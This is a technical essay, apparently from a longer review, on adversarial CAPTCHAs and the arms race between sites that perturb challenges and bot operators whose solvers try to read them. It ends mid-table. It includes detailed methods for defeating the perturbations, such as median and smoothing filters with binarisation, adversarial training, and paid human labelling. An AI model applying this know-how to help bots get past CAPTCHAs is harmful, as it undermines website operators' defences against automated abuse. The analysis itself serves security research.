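Pass rates don't count visitors who look at a speckled picture and close the page without answering. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) calls user abandonment an important and understudied cost, since every abandoned purchase or registration may be a loss to the website. People may also put up with more on a government-service site than they would in a shop, because they can't get the service elsewhere.

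advCAPTCHA's designers used masks to leave people some clean strokes or clean background to read by. If every pixel of a 192-by-64 picture changes by 0.05, a mask that protects half of the pixels cuts the straight-line size of the perturbation from about 5.5 to 3.9. The site gives something up in return, because the perturbation now has fewer pixels with which to raise the surrogate's loss. A mask is therefore worth having only if it protects the parts that people rely on more than solvers do.

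Researchers have since tried other ways to reduce the noise people see. Using only the sign of each gradient changes every pixel by the same amount. In *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, Litman and Hajaj (2026) instead scale the changes by dividing the gradients by the largest one. For gradients of 2, −0.5 and 0.1 and a limit of 0.1, the changes are 0.1, 0.025 and 0.005 in size instead of 0.1 each, so most of the noise goes where it has the most effect.

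On its own, this made the pictures cleaner but the noise easier to remove. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, undid 14.07% of the perturbations, compared with 3.97% of those made with the sign method. Litman and Hajaj then spread a little noise back over the weaker pixels, which lowered the share undone to 3.07%.

Litman and Hajaj also found that some wrong answers are easier to induce than others. Making a classifier mistake a Shetland sheepdog for a sea lion took 175 steps and a strength of 0.145, while making it mistake the dog for a hognose snake took 76 steps and a strength of 0.025. For a text challenge, the equivalent would be to push a Q towards O rather than 7, or to accept any wrong answer, as advCAPTCHA does. They say their framework suits high-volume deployment, but they tested it on image classifiers in the laboratory, so it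 still needs a live trial like advCAPTCHA's.

### How far can one trust the figures?

Chance is unlikely to explain the falls. Even if only 1,000 of the answers in an experiment came from confidently identified bots, the margin of error around 12% would be about two percentage points either way, assuming the answers were independent.

The answers probably weren't independent, because thousands of them can come from one solver. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many different solvers visited the site, and nobody outside the operators knows that number. Changes in the mix of solvers could also move the average even if no solver changed. Suppose one solver reads 24% of perturbed challenges and another reads 10%. If they send equal traffic, the site measures an average of 17%. If the better solver's share falls to a seventh of the traffic, the average drops to 12%, which is exactly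 the gain credited to feedback.

Changes in the solvers or in who was running them could have affected the figures throughout the nine months. The perturbations worked better than the figures suggest if operators improved their solvers during that time, but worse if the more capable operators left for easier sites. To separate these explanations, a site has to keep serving the old challenges to a random share of its bots while it tests the new ones on the rest.

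Retries distort the average too. Suppose two bots each retry until they get in once. One's solver succeeds half the time and needs two attempts on average, while the other's succeeds 5% of the time and needs 20. Together they make 22 attempts, so the measured solve rate is 9%, even though both bots got in and the perturbation barely affected one of them. A low solve rate can therefore come from many failing bots that keep trying. The share of bots that eventually get in would be a useful second figure.

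The site also tested only bots that its risk system recognised with high confidence. These are likely to be the careless ones, which reuse the same browser set-up or send requests at an inhuman rate. An operator who hides those signs may well run a better solver too, so I expect the solve rate over all bots to be higher than 12%, though the trial doesn't show how much higher.

People mixed in with the bots would have the opposite effect, making the bots' measured solve rate too high. If 5% of the supposed bots were people, and they passed 85.5% of the time, a measured rate of 12% would mean the real bots solved only about 8% of challenges. The same 5% would hardly affect the starting rate of 76%, because people and bots did almost equally well on ordinary challenges.

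Some of the answers that came through bots may also have been typed by paid workers. If those workers read perturbed challenges as well as other people do, they could account for the entire 12% by supplying only 14% of the answers, even if the automated solvers solved none. That is an extreme case, but a smaller share of paid workers would also help explain why feedback helped so little, because their correct answers would have trained the surrogate to treat good perturbations as ineffective.

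No independent team has repeated the trial. A repeat would be hard to arrange because it needs a busy site, a good risk system and an owner willing to publish how often bots get in. The results are from 2020, and *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes getting past CAPTCHAs as a lucrative business in which the challenges, suppliers and solvers have all changed a lot in a decade. The advCAPTCHA trial also predates the general-purpose multimodal models that now make solving cheap.

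### Did solve rates stay above 30%?

Shao and colleagues, who designed Robust Text CAPTCHA, briefly dismissed the advCAPTCHA results. They objected that solvers still read more than 30% of advCAPTCHA's challenges, and that the method depends on querying the solvers it is meant to stop.

The first objection holds for the 36% that advCAPTCHA reached with its best perturbations, but not for the 17% after wider training or the 12% after feedback. A figure of "more than 10%" would have been correct for the finished system, and the objection would still have been serious.

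In the second objection, Shao and colleagues fairly describe querying as slower and more complicated, and they point out that the site first has to work out which visitors are bots. The trial supports them more than they seem to have noticed, since the version of advCAPTCHA that didn't use the solvers' answers already reached 17%.

In their own experiments, the researchers trained most of the target models themselves, but they also tested two commercial text readers. The attack had a real effect on Baidu's, which read 19% of single characters before it and none after. Huawei's fell from 4% to 3%, but we can learn little about the perturbations from that result. It could barely read the characters to begin with, so anyone running a bot on that site would have picked a different reader.

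Robust Text CAPTCHA seems easier for people to solve. Paid workers correctly read 91.25% of 400 perturbed challenges and took 8.5 seconds on average, while advCAPTCHA's perturbed challenges had a pass rate of 85.5% and took 9.6 seconds. With 400 challenges, the margin of error is about three points, so the difference in pass rates probably isn't due to chance alone. But paid workers have more practice at this sort of task than visitors to a government site. Shao and colleagues also left out seven characters that people confuse, including 0, O and S. Any site can do the same, which might offset some of the difficulty that perturbations add for people.

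advCAPTCHA had a mediocre result against real bots, while Robust Text CAPTCHA's excellent result was against models in a laboratory. On its live site, advCAPTCHA faced unknown solvers, unknown filters and perhaps human workers, all of which could change a solve rate measured in the laboratory. Nobody has tested Robust Text CAPTCHA under those conditions, and it could turn out better or worse than 12%.

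### What have others deployed since?

In their August 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues grade the evidence for each method as laboratory, external or operational. Laboratory evidence comes from tests on the researchers' own models. External evidence comes from tests on something they don't control, such as a commercial service or human users, and operational evidence comes from sustained use. Of the 16 adversarial CAPTCHA methods they cover, eight reach the external level and the other eight have only laboratory evidence.

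The external level doesn't require a test against someone else's solver. DeepCAPTCHA, for instance, reaches it through tests on people, which show only that a challenge is usable.

The survey leaves out advCAPTCHA, so its finding doesn't hold for the whole field. The trial would clearly count as external. Whether nine months of experiments count as sustained use depends on the definition, but they come closer than anything in the table. They also meet one of the survey's recommendations for future work, to report human usability together with resistance to solvers.

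CAPTCHA companies have more bots to test on than any researcher, but they have published little about perturbations. Arkose Labs, which sells puzzle challenges to websites, gives the most specific account. In its example, the visitor has to find the picture in which the hands show four fingers in total. The company says it can compute perturbations with a fast gradient method or by optimisation, using several models at once. It then trains its models on the perturbed pictures, computes stronger perturbations against the retrained models, and repeats the process.

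This cycle resembles advCAPTCHA's. The one large difference is that Arkose Labs acts as both attacker and defender and guesses what an operator would do with the new pictures, while advCAPTCHA learns from the answers the operator's solver gave.

Arkose Labs reports that solvers' accuracy on the puzzle fell from about 8% to about 3%. This is a larger relative drop than advCAPTCHA got from its best perturbations alone, and the final accuracy is lower than advCAPTCHA's 12%. But Arkose Labs trained these solvers itself and doesn't say whether it also used them to compute the perturbations. If it did, the drop to 3% is unimpressive, because a site should be able to fool its own model nearly every time. The account is undated and ends with an invitation to book a demonstration.

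hCaptcha, another provider, has made a vaguer claim. After researchers showed how to get past its picture challenges, a spokesperson told The Record, in *Cloudflare says new hCaptcha bypass doesn't impact its implementation*, that the company already used the countermeasures they had suggested. It also admitted that its free version would not stop every automated attack. In February 2026 hCaptcha (2026) wrote that its challenges still worked against bots and agents, and pointed to recent attack data. That is a claim about its challenges in general, so it can't be credited to perturbations. The company does describe the benefit much as advCAPTCHA's results suggest one should, as a higher cost for the attacker (here the solver operator) and a slower attack.

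GeeTest says it replaces 300,000 pictures every hour and alters them in ways that make them hard for bots to recognize. GeeTest (2023) also reports that since 2016 it has used neural style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. Neither practice is necessarily an adversarial attack. A restyled picture may confuse a solver because it looks unfamiliar, and a new picture defeats an operator who has stored the old answers, but a site can restyle and replace pictures without computing a gradient.

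Whether Google uses adversarial noise in reCAPTCHA is mostly guesswork. Lambda Labs' *Google is probably using Adversarial Noise for reCAPTCHA* describes failing three rounds of picture challenges and noticing noise in them that looked like the output of a neural network. The noise may have been deliberate, or it may have come from compression or ordinary image processing, and an outsider can't tell which from a few pictures.

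## Which defences protect a solver?

An operator whose solver starts to fail can collect the new challenges, pay people to label them and retrain the solver. Labels cost money, so the operator has reason to try cheaper measures first. It can clean the picture before the solver reads it, train the solver on its own perturbations, or change the answers that the site uses to train its surrogate. In laboratory tests, cleaning the picture defeats perturbations that were not designed to survive it. Training on the operator's own perturbations recovers up to half of the challenges if the operator guesses the site's method. Measures that only hide the solver's gradient recover little.

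### Filtering the picture

Suppose nine neighbouring background pixels have a value of 0.1, and a perturbation raises the centre one to 0.9. A median filter takes the middle value of the nine, which is still 0.1, so the change disappears. A plain average gives 0.19, which removes most of it, and binarisation then turns the pixel black and removes the rest. (A Gaussian filter also averages, but gives nearer pixels more weight.)

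Shi and colleagues tested nine filters, with and without binarisation, on rows of four handwritten digits. Their solver was LeNet, a small early neural network, which solved 95.9% of the challenges before perturbation and none after it. These are the solve rates once the operator cleans the pictures:

| What the perturbation keeps small | Binarisation only | Median filter only | Median filter and binarisation | Best result |
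|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel (L∞) | 83.3% | 12.8% | 69.0% | 94.2% |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 73.5% | 0.05% | 35.1% | 78.3% |
| Number of changed pixels (L0) | 1.4% | 17.8% | 12.8% | 32.7% |
| Number of changed pixels, chosen greedily | 13.9% | 24.3% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

The 94.2% came from applying a smoothing filter and then binarisation, which together undo almost all of the site's changes to the image. Binarisation removes most of an L∞ perturbation, which changes every pixel slightly, because few pixels cross the threshold between black and white. It leaves specks from an L0 perturbation, which changes a few pixels a lot.

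No filter was best against every perturbation, but an operator can find one that works without knowing which kind the site uses. The site admits the bot when its answer is right and refuses it when it is wrong, so the operator can try several filters and compare the results. With gaps as large as 94% against 13%, a few dozen attempts per filter would be enough.

A filter can also damage the text. Xu and colleagues point out that a filter with a larger neighbourhood removes more noise but also more of the meaning. In Shi and colleagues' tests, LeNet never solved more than 1.4% of challenges when a filter replaced each pixel with the darkest one nearby, probably because the filter removed parts of the digits' strokes. The smoothing filter with binarisation can't have done much damage, since LeNet came within two percentage points of its ordinary solve rate even on perturbed pictures.

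### Noise that survives a filter

DeepCAPTCHA's designers found that the median filter was the best at removing noise, as Xu and colleagues recount, so they built it into the procedure that computes the noise. After each step, they filtered the picture, checked whether a network could recognise it, and added more noise until the network failed. This guarantees that the noise still fools that network after that filter is applied. Against any other filter or network, the site again relies on the noise transferring.

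Shi and colleagues say that this noise can't be used for text challenges, apparently because only the shape of each character matters. An operator can therefore throw away colour, shading and background, although removing them would ruin a photograph.

Terada and colleagues put the perturbation into the coarse waves of the picture instead of the fine ones. If a perturbation raises all nine pixels in the example from 0.1 to 0.3, their median and average are both 0.3, so neither filter removes it. Binarisation with a threshold of 0.5 would still remove it. Matsuura and colleagues blurred the picture before perturbing it, so that blurring it again would destroy the characters. People also found the resulting pictures hard to read.

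aCAPTCHA's frequency-domain noise leaves the coarse waves alone and changes the fine ones. Shi and colleagues argue that this alters the edges of each character, which filtering and binarisation can't restore. They tested the noise against the same nine filters, always followed by binarisation. The median filter had let LeNet solve 69% of the L∞ challenges, but on the new ones it let LeNet solve at most 0.02%. The filter itself clearly left the digits legible, so the frequency noise really did survive it.

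Smoothing filters worked better for the operator. With the most favourable filter, LeNet solved up to 11.7% of challenges, NetInNet up to 28.9% and MaxoutNet up to 38.5%. Shi and colleagues correctly conclude that the challenges remain much more secure than ordinary ones. But the operator needed only standard image software to reach 38.5%, about 26 times the 1.5% ceiling.

It's also unclear which frequencies the noise changed. Shi and colleagues describe the central 8-by-8 block of the frequency grid as the high-frequency part in one experiment and as the low-frequency part in another. Both descriptions could be right, because programs arrange the grid in two ways. But if they are, the site could change only the 64 values in the block in the first experiment and only the values outside it in the second. Anyone reproducing the filter results would have to settle this, because a smoothing filter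 removes mostly high frequencies.

Filters were much less useful on photographs, where binarisation isn't an option. The highest solve rate with any filter was 33.1%, up from 26.2% without one, for the classifier ResNet50 on pictures perturbed using GoogLeNet as the surrogate. On pictures perturbed using VGG, a better surrogate, no filter raised ResNet50's solve rate above 7%.

How well a filter protects a solver depends on whether the site anticipated it. *RobustBlack* cites a study in which processing the input made black-box attacks about seven times less effective when the attacker (here the site) didn't know about it. Attacks that allowed for the processing overcame it easily. rCAPTCHA likewise overcame binarisation on text by using a smooth approximation of it. A filter therefore helps the operator only until the site notices that more bots are getting in and works out why.

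### Purification and randomised inputs

A fixed filter treats every picture alike. Newer defences either learn what perturbations look like or process each picture in an unpredictable way. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* reports a test of BP-DAC's generated pictures against four of them, in front of classifiers for photographs:

| Defence | How it works | Pictures still misread |
|---|---|---|
| NRP | A network trained to remove perturbations cleans the picture | 100% |
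| HGD | A network cleans the picture so that the classifier's internal features match those of the original | 95.7% |
| R&P | The program resizes the picture and pads its edges at random | 97.1% |
| RS | The classifier votes over many copies with random noise added | 100% |

These defences worked better against the four other image generators in the comparison. AdvDiff, the most effective of the four, fooled the classifier between 53.8% and 82.8% of the time, depending on the defence.

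The defences were designed to protect classifiers from small perturbations added to real photographs. NRP and HGD learn to recover the clean photograph, and RS can guarantee an answer only if the total change is below a certain size. BP-DAC instead steers a diffusion model while it draws a new picture, so there is no clean original to recover and no small change to bound. An operator who wanted to purify such pictures would train the purifier on similar ones, which it could generate with its own diffusion model. The experiment didn't include a defence adapted in this way, so its results are weak evidence of how well an operator who expects this attack could resist it.

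The comparison also lacks two controls. It doesn't show how often the defended classifier misreads unsteered generated pictures. A classifier that votes over noisy copies might get many of those wrong anyway, and those errors would be wrongly attributed to BP-DAC. The researchers also didn't test whether people could still name the object. BP-DAC could again check its pictures against the target classifier.

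Even if the results are taken at face value, an operator still has options. The classifier read 4.3% of pictures with HGD and 2.9% with R&P, both above the 1.5% ceiling for a challenge with a single picture.

### Training on home-made perturbations

The operator can also use adversarial training, in which the solver is trained on images that the operator has perturbed. Xu and colleagues cite the cost of human labelling as a drawback of this method, but the operator needs that labelling only if it collects challenges from the site. If it generates images from its own text, it already knows the answers.

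Adversarial training gave the highest solve rates of any defence that Shi and colleagues tried against their frequency noise. The site's surrogate was MaxoutNet and the solver was LeNet. LeNet solved between 21.3% and 28.4% of the site's challenges when the operator generated its training perturbations on other networks, and between 39.4% and 48.6% when the operator also used MaxoutNet. Adversarial training also raised the solve rate on ordinary challenges from 95.9% to about 97%.

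Shi and colleagues consider their challenges resilient because a real operator would struggle to guess the site's surrogate and method. I think that understates the problem for the site, because a 21.3% success rate lets a bot in about once in every five attempts. But they are right that the experiment favours the operator. Even in the harder version, the operator trained on perturbations from the same four frequency-based methods that the site used, and only the network was different.

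Shao and colleagues tested an operator that guesses wrong. It trained on one-step gradient perturbations, while the site used Robust Text CAPTCHA, which also overlays a wrong character and shifts the colours. They separately tested 15 image filters on solvers with ordinary training. The figures are the shares of single characters that each solver read:

| Solver | No defence | Best of 15 filters | Adversarial training |
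|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 7.0% | 11.1% | 17.7% |
| DenseNet169 | 6.3% | 17.7% | 4.4% |
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| LeNet | 3.0% | 4.4% | not tested |
| GoogLeNet | 2.2% | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| VGG19 (the surrogate) | 0% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

Adversarial training helped AlexNet a lot, made little difference to most of the other models and may have hurt DenseNet169. Blurring filters helped several models more. But none of these defences brought a solver close to the roughly 35% it needs to reach the 1.5% ceiling. The best rate in the table, 17.7%, corresponds to solving about one challenge in a thousand if errors are independent.

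The adversarial training was probably too weak to be a fair test. The operator trained on perturbations no larger than 16, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. That is 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the site's limit was 0.1. The perturbed pictures also made up half of each training batch but counted for only 23% of the loss, because each had a weight of 0.3. An operator could easily train on larger perturbations and give them more weight. It could also combine adversarial training with blurring, which Shao and colleagues didn't try. Their 15 filters didn't include binarisation, which worked well against aCAPTCHA's simpler perturbations but should be less effective against the photographic backgrounds in Robust Text CAPTCHA.

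The claim that solvers read fewer than one challenge in a million was calculated from single-character rates, and it also fails when solvers use these defences. Several solvers exceeded that rate on four characters without any defence, and all six networks in the table exceed it with the best filter.

The test set was too small to support such a figure. The reported rates are all multiples of about 1/271, which suggests that the researchers tested 271 characters. LeNet would then have read eight of them correctly, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 5.7%. Raising those rates to the fourth power, for four characters, gives a success rate between one challenge in 20 million and one in 94,000. The small sample also makes the best of the 15 filters look better than it is, since one of them is likely to do well by luck. It is safer to conclude that Robust Text CAPTCHA held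 up against some simple defences by a wide margin.

Adversarial training blocks nearly all transfer attacks on photographs with small perturbations, and *RobustBlack* compares different versions of it. The transfer attack LGV fooled networks with plain adversarial training 2.3% to 2.9% of the time, and networks that had also trained on more heavily varied data only about 1% of the time. Enlarging the network without changing the training had little effect. For an operator, this suggests adding variety to the training pictures before trying a bigger model.

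### Why hiding the gradient doesn't help

Since perturbations come from gradients, a natural defence is to make the solver's gradient useless. *Defensive distillation* does this by changing how a network turns its scores into probabilities. If the network gives character i a score of z_i, then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is called the *temperature* and is normally 1. The operator trains one network at a high temperature, then trains the solver to match its probabilities at the same temperature.

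At T = 100, the value that Shi and colleagues used, a solver that should read a character as Q with a probability of 0.9 and as O with 0.1 has to score Q higher than O by 100 × ln 9, or about 220. In the standard method, the operator sets the temperature back to 1 before using the solver. The gap stays the same, so the probability of O drops to about 10⁻⁹⁵. The gradient of the loss shrinks in proportion, and a computer working at ordinary precision rounds it to zero. Someone who tried to compute a perturbation on this solver would not learn which pixels to change.

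But the site never computes anything on the solver. It uses the gradient of the surrogate, which has a normal temperature. If the two models make similar mistakes, the perturbation transfers even if the solver's own gradient is zero. The defence also doesn't stop the site from improving the surrogate. Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest, so the solver submits the same characters at any temperature, and the site learns just as much from them.

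Distillation can fail even against an attacker who has the solver. Xu and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner broke it with an attack that uses a model's scores before the model converts them to probabilities.

*Thermometer encoding* replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.57 becomes 1111100000. A slightly different value usually gives the same row, so the encoding can remove small perturbations, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shi and colleagues used 16 levels, which are 0.0625 apart, so any change of 0.1 still crosses at least one level. The encoding therefore gives a solver little protection against a site that can use visible perturbations.

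Here is how LeNet did with each defence against frequency noise computed on MaxoutNet. The ranges cover the four ways of generating the noise:

| Defence | Ordinary challenges solved | Perturbed challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 0% |
| Defensive distillation | 94.4% | 5.0% to 6.8% |
| Thermometer encoding | 92.4% | 7.7% to 12.2% |
| Smoothing filter and binarisation | not reported | 7.2% to 10.9% |
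| Adversarial training without MaxoutNet | 97.0% | 21.3% to 28.4% |
| Adversarial training with MaxoutNet | 97.1% | 39.4% to 48.6% |

Distillation did slightly worse than an ordinary filter, and thermometer encoding did about as well as one. They lowered the solve rate on ordinary challenges by 1.5 and 3.5 percentage points respectively. All of the trained defences also included binarisation, which may account for some of the solve rate they recovered. Even the 5% solve rate with distillation is more than three times the ceiling, so a bot that keeps trying would get in.

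Adversarial training can accidentally hide a model's gradient without making the model more robust. *RobustBlack* summarises experiments by Papernot and colleagues in which training on small perturbations only hid the gradient, and attacks using a surrogate succeeded with perturbations twice the size. Training on larger perturbations did make the model more robust. The operator in Shao and colleagues' test may have made this mistake by training on smaller perturbations than the site used.

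### Changing the answers

A site that retrains its surrogate depends on the answers that bots submit, so a solver's operator could also try to spoil those answers. Companies that sell access to a model face a similar problem with people who probe or copy it. One defence listed in *RobustBlack* changes the scores a model returns so that they point an attacker in the wrong direction. It keeps the top answer the same, so it hardly affects honest customers.

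A solver doesn't have this freedom, because it submits only a string, and that string must be correct. The site also has the correct answer to every challenge. An operator can disguise the solver's mistakes, but can hide a correct answer only by submitting a wrong one and failing the challenge. aCAPTCHA and Robust Text CAPTCHA weren't tested against defences of this kind, so what follows is inferred from other kinds of model and from arithmetic.

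The advCAPTCHA trial gives a rough limit on what an operator could gain from deliberate wrong answers. The site's perturbations cut the solve rate to 17% without feedback and to 12% with it. If the wrong answers made the feedback completely useless, the solve rate would return to 17%, minus the correct answers the operator gave up. Giving up more than 29% of its correct answers would leave the operator worse off than before. A small number of wrong answers probably wouldn't be enough, since changing about 1% of the labels hardly affected the copies in Oliynyk and colleagues' tests.

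A solver could mislead the surrogate without losing accuracy if it gave false answers only to challenges it would fail anyway. If it read 7KQM as 7KOM, for example, it could submit 7KXM, and the surrogate would learn that the solver confuses Q with X instead of O. But the solver would have to use its own confidence to guess which of its answers are wrong, and Xu and colleagues observe that adversarial examples make models err with high confidence.

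The same difficulty limits *withholding*, where the solver asks for another challenge whenever it is unsure. A solver with a 12% solve rate that could recognise half of its failures would skip 44 of every 100 challenges and solve 12 of the remaining 56, or 21%. The site would lose 44 wrong answers that it could have learned from. However, it would see the repeated requests for new challenges and could count each one as a failed attempt.

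A solver can *randomise* its answers by varying its processing each time, for instance by resizing the picture at random. *RobustBlack* cites work in which randomness protected photo classifiers with little loss of accuracy, and worked better inside the network than on the input. Those experiments tested attacks that estimate gradients from small differences between responses, which a little randomness hides. A surrogate learns from thousands of different pictures, so much of the randomness should average out. I expect this defence to slow the site's attack more than stop it.

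An *ensemble* of solvers that vote on each character could raise the solve rate as well as confuse the site. At a solve rate of 12%, a solver reads about 59% of characters correctly. If three solvers made independent errors, voting would raise their character accuracy to between 63% and 73%, depending on how often the wrong readings agreed, and the solve rate to between 16% and 29%. But the errors won't be independent, since perturbations transfer well between solvers.

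Evidence from photographs on whether ensembles help is mixed. *RobustBlack* mentions a study suggesting that they do when the attacker can't see their gradients. In its own tests, however, seven of the attacks fooled a mixture of an ordinary and a hardened model more easily than models with plain adversarial training, probably because the ordinary model resembled the attackers' surrogates. An operator who builds an ensemble should therefore probably leave out its older solvers. The operator would also have to pay for running several models on every challenge.

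An operator can mislead the site without losing any solves by sending some of the challenges to paid workers, whose answers would contaminate the surrogate's training data as other people's do. The operator pays for each answer, but the answer also gets a bot past the CAPTCHA. Damaging the surrogate helps every other operator on the site too, so few would pay workers for that reason alone.

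## What happens when the solver learns from its failures too?

advCAPTCHA's designers simulated offline what happens when an operator retrains its solver on the site's own perturbed challenges. A solver that read 7% of perturbed challenges improved to 43% after training on 100,000 labelled ones. When the site then retrained its surrogate on 100,000 of the solver's answers, the solve rate fell to 13%. Each party can undo most of the other's progress, so a lot depends on who reacts faster and what each round costs.

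### What each side learns from an attempt

Both parties get feedback from the same attempt, but the site gets more of it:

| | Site | Solver operator |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The solver's answer and the correct one | The picture, its own answer, and whether the site accepted it |
| What a label costs | Nothing, once the site has recognised the bot | Nothing if the site accepts the answer, otherwise a person's time |
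| What slows it down | Recognising bots, which took advCAPTCHA about a week | Labelling, which takes 100 people less than three hours for 100,000 challenges |

The three-hour figure is based on 9.6 seconds per challenge, the average time people spent on advCAPTCHA's perturbed challenges. The operator also needs only a few dozen attempts to notice that the site has changed something.

An accepted answer gives the operator a complete and certain label, while a rejection only rules out one of 1.68 million possible strings. The solver's probabilities can make a rejection more useful. If the solver gave 7KOM a probability of 0.5 and 7KQM 0.4, a rejection of 7KOM raises the probability of 7KQM to 0.8. This works only if the solver's probabilities are sensible, but perturbations often make a model confident in a wrong answer.

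### Training on accepted answers

Boštík, Horák and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-supervised deep learning approach to break common CAPTCHAs*, simulated an operator who never pays for a label. Their solver cut each picture into single characters and classified them separately. For digits, it started with only 500 synthetic pictures, 50 of each digit. It then attempted 50,000 challenges, kept those it had answered entirely correctly, and trained on them. These were the solve rates after six rounds:

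| Characters in use | 5 per challenge | 7 per challenge | 10 per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.8% | 78.8% | 26.2% |
| Lower-case letters | 32.9% | 20.4% | 1.1% |
| Letters and digits that are hard to confuse | 38.5% | 19.9% | 2.5% |

Long challenges slow this kind of learning because the operator gets no label if even one character is wrong. If its errors are independent, a solver that reads half of all characters correctly would produce labels for about 3% of five-character challenges but only 0.1% of ten-character ones.

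Some characters rarely appeared in fully correct answers, so the solver tended to get worse at recognizing them. Boštík and colleagues prevented this by adding the original synthetic pictures to the training data in every round. advCAPTCHA includes the surrogate's original challenges in its retraining loss for the same reason.

The solve rates in the table are probably too high. The program correctly split only 80% of five-digit challenges into characters, so 94.8% can hardly be the share of all challenges solved, and the paper's abstract gives 80%. The solver also seems to have worked on the same 50,000 pictures in every round, whereas a real site keeps generating new ones.

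The simulated site didn't perturb its challenges or take any other measures against the solver. If a site does perturb them, labels from solved challenges should help the solver less, because they come only from challenges where the perturbation failed. A solver with a 7% solve rate would collect 7,000 labels from 100,000 attempts, and few of them would help it with the other 93,000.

It is difficult for a site to hide its verdicts from solvers. UTS-CAPTCHA, a picture-based scheme, was meant to stop solvers from learning in this way, but Hernández-Castro, Li and R-Moreno (2020), in *All About Uncertainties and Traps*, found a statistical flaw that leaked the correct labels of its pictures. A text site that never repeats a challenge doesn't have that problem, but it still reveals its verdict whenever it lets a visitor in.

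### Paying for labels on the rejected ones

The most useful challenges for retraining are the ones the solver got wrong, and for those the operator needs another source of labels. *CAPTCHAs Are Still in Danger* (Na, Park and colleagues, 2020) proposed a solver that the operator updates in small steps. According to Xu and colleagues, when the site rejects the solver's answers, people label recent challenges and the operator fine-tunes the solver on them. The operator therefore pays for labels only when the site has changed something, and doesn't have to train a new solver from scratch.

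Xu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of human work, and one person would indeed need about 267 hours to label 100,000 challenges. But GeeTest's *CAPTCHA Hacking Landscape in 2020* puts the price of human solving services at about $1.50 per 1,000 challenges, so 100,000 labels would cost about $150. That price comes from one vendor and is several years old, but many operators could afford the labels even at ten times the price.

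The timing of the label also matters. If the solver saves a rejected picture and a worker labels it later, nobody checks the answer, and people misread 14.5% of advCAPTCHA's perturbed challenges. If the worker answers while the challenge is still open, the site checks the label. A correct answer then gives the operator both access to the site and a training example for the same 0.15 cents.

### One round, then five

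The advCAPTCHA simulation gives stronger evidence that feedback helps than the live trial does. Retraining the surrogate on solvers' answers cut the solve rate by 70% in the simulation and 29% in the trial. The difference makes sense because the simulated solver had just learned to read the old perturbations, which made the old surrogate a poor model of it.

However, the solver's answers may not account for the whole fall in its solve rate. The operator had trained the solver on perturbations from the old surrogate, and it might have struggled with any new kind. Comparing the retrained surrogate with a fresh one trained without the answers would show how much they contributed. If the fresh surrogate also brought the solve rate down to, say, 20%, a site could get most of the benefit just by changing surrogates regularly.

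The designers repeated the exchange for five rounds, and the solve rate rose slowly. In the first round, the operator gained 36 percentage points and the site took back 30, leaving the solve rate 6 points higher than at the start. A slow rise is still bad for the site, though better than a quick collapse of its defence. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the solve rate would level off.

The solve rate at the end of a round also leaves out how long each party stays ahead. Suppose that the site takes S days to respond to a retrained solver, and the operator takes O days to respond to new perturbations. If the solve rate keeps switching between 43% and 13%, its average over time is

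(43 × S + 13 × O) / (S + O)

The average is 28% when each side needs a week, 39% when the operator needs a day and the site a week, and 17% when those times are reversed. The site is likely to be the slower side, so it would probably gain more from identifying bots faster than from slightly improving its surrogate.

A newer experiment tests whether a site can still fool a solver that has been through several rounds of retraining. Litman and Hajaj retrained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, in five phases, adding 10,000 newly perturbed photographs each time. They then counted how many steps they needed to fool it, using three ways of choosing the wrong answer to aim for:

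| Wrong answer to aim for | Steps in phase 1 | Steps in phase 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.9 | 62.2 |
| A category that classifiers often confuse with the right one | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| A category that this classifier ranks fairly high for this picture | 21.3 | 23.8 |

When the site chose its target well, retraining hardly increased the work. But Litman and Hajaj computed the perturbations on the retrained classifier itself. A real site would have to compute them on a surrogate, so the experiment is closer to a best case in which feedback has made the surrogate a perfect copy. It also doesn't measure the solve rate of a solver the site can't see.

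Elsewhere in the same paper, fooling MobileNetV2 with a random target took about 3 steps instead of 43. Either the first phase of retraining made the classifier far harder to fool, or the two experiments used different settings. If retraining explains the difference, the operator got most of the benefit in the first phase, and the site is worse off than the flat numbers afterwards suggest.

Litman and Hajaj also point out that retraining made the classifier worse on ordinary photographs. Its AUC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.971 to between 0.945 and 0.950. This would be a problem for a company that needs its classifier for other things. A solver's operator has little reason to care if the target site perturbs every challenge, and could keep a second model for sites that don't.

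### Five solvers at once

A busy site faces several solvers, and feedback works less well against a group. In tests of advCAPTCHA, training one surrogate on the answers of five solvers lowered their average solve rate from 43% to 23%, a 47% reduction, compared with 70% against a single solver.

A surrogate fits several solvers less well than it fits one, because the solvers make different mistakes. Suppose five solvers see the same perturbed picture of 7KQM. Two read it correctly, two answer 7KOM and one answers 7KGM. The surrogate minimises its average loss by giving these three strings probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which leaves a loss of 1.055 that more training can't reduce. With only one solver to imitate, the loss could approach zero. The surrogate becomes a blend that matches none of the five, and its gradient may point in a direction that only some of them share.

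An average of 23% could also include a solver that the perturbations barely affect. If four solvers each solved 10% and the fifth solved 75%, the average would be 23%. Customers of the four weak solvers would have good reason to switch to the fifth, and the site's measured solve rate would then climb towards 75% without any retraining. The best solver's result therefore matters to a site at least as much as the average.

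The site could instead sort the bots' answers by solver, train a surrogate for each, and compute perturbations that fool all of the surrogates. Bots that share a browser set-up, or that keep confusing the same letters, probably use the same solver. But each surrogate would learn from only a fraction of the answers. A perturbation that has to fool several models may also need to be larger, which makes the challenge harder for people.

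### Why 1,000 labels weren't enough

Unlike advCAPTCHA's simulated solver, the solvers that Shao and colleagues tested against Robust Text CAPTCHA gained almost nothing from labelled challenges. The researchers trained six new networks on 1,000 labelled examples and tested them on characters with four backgrounds that hadn't appeared in training. The average share of characters that each network read was:

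| Solver | Training examples | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
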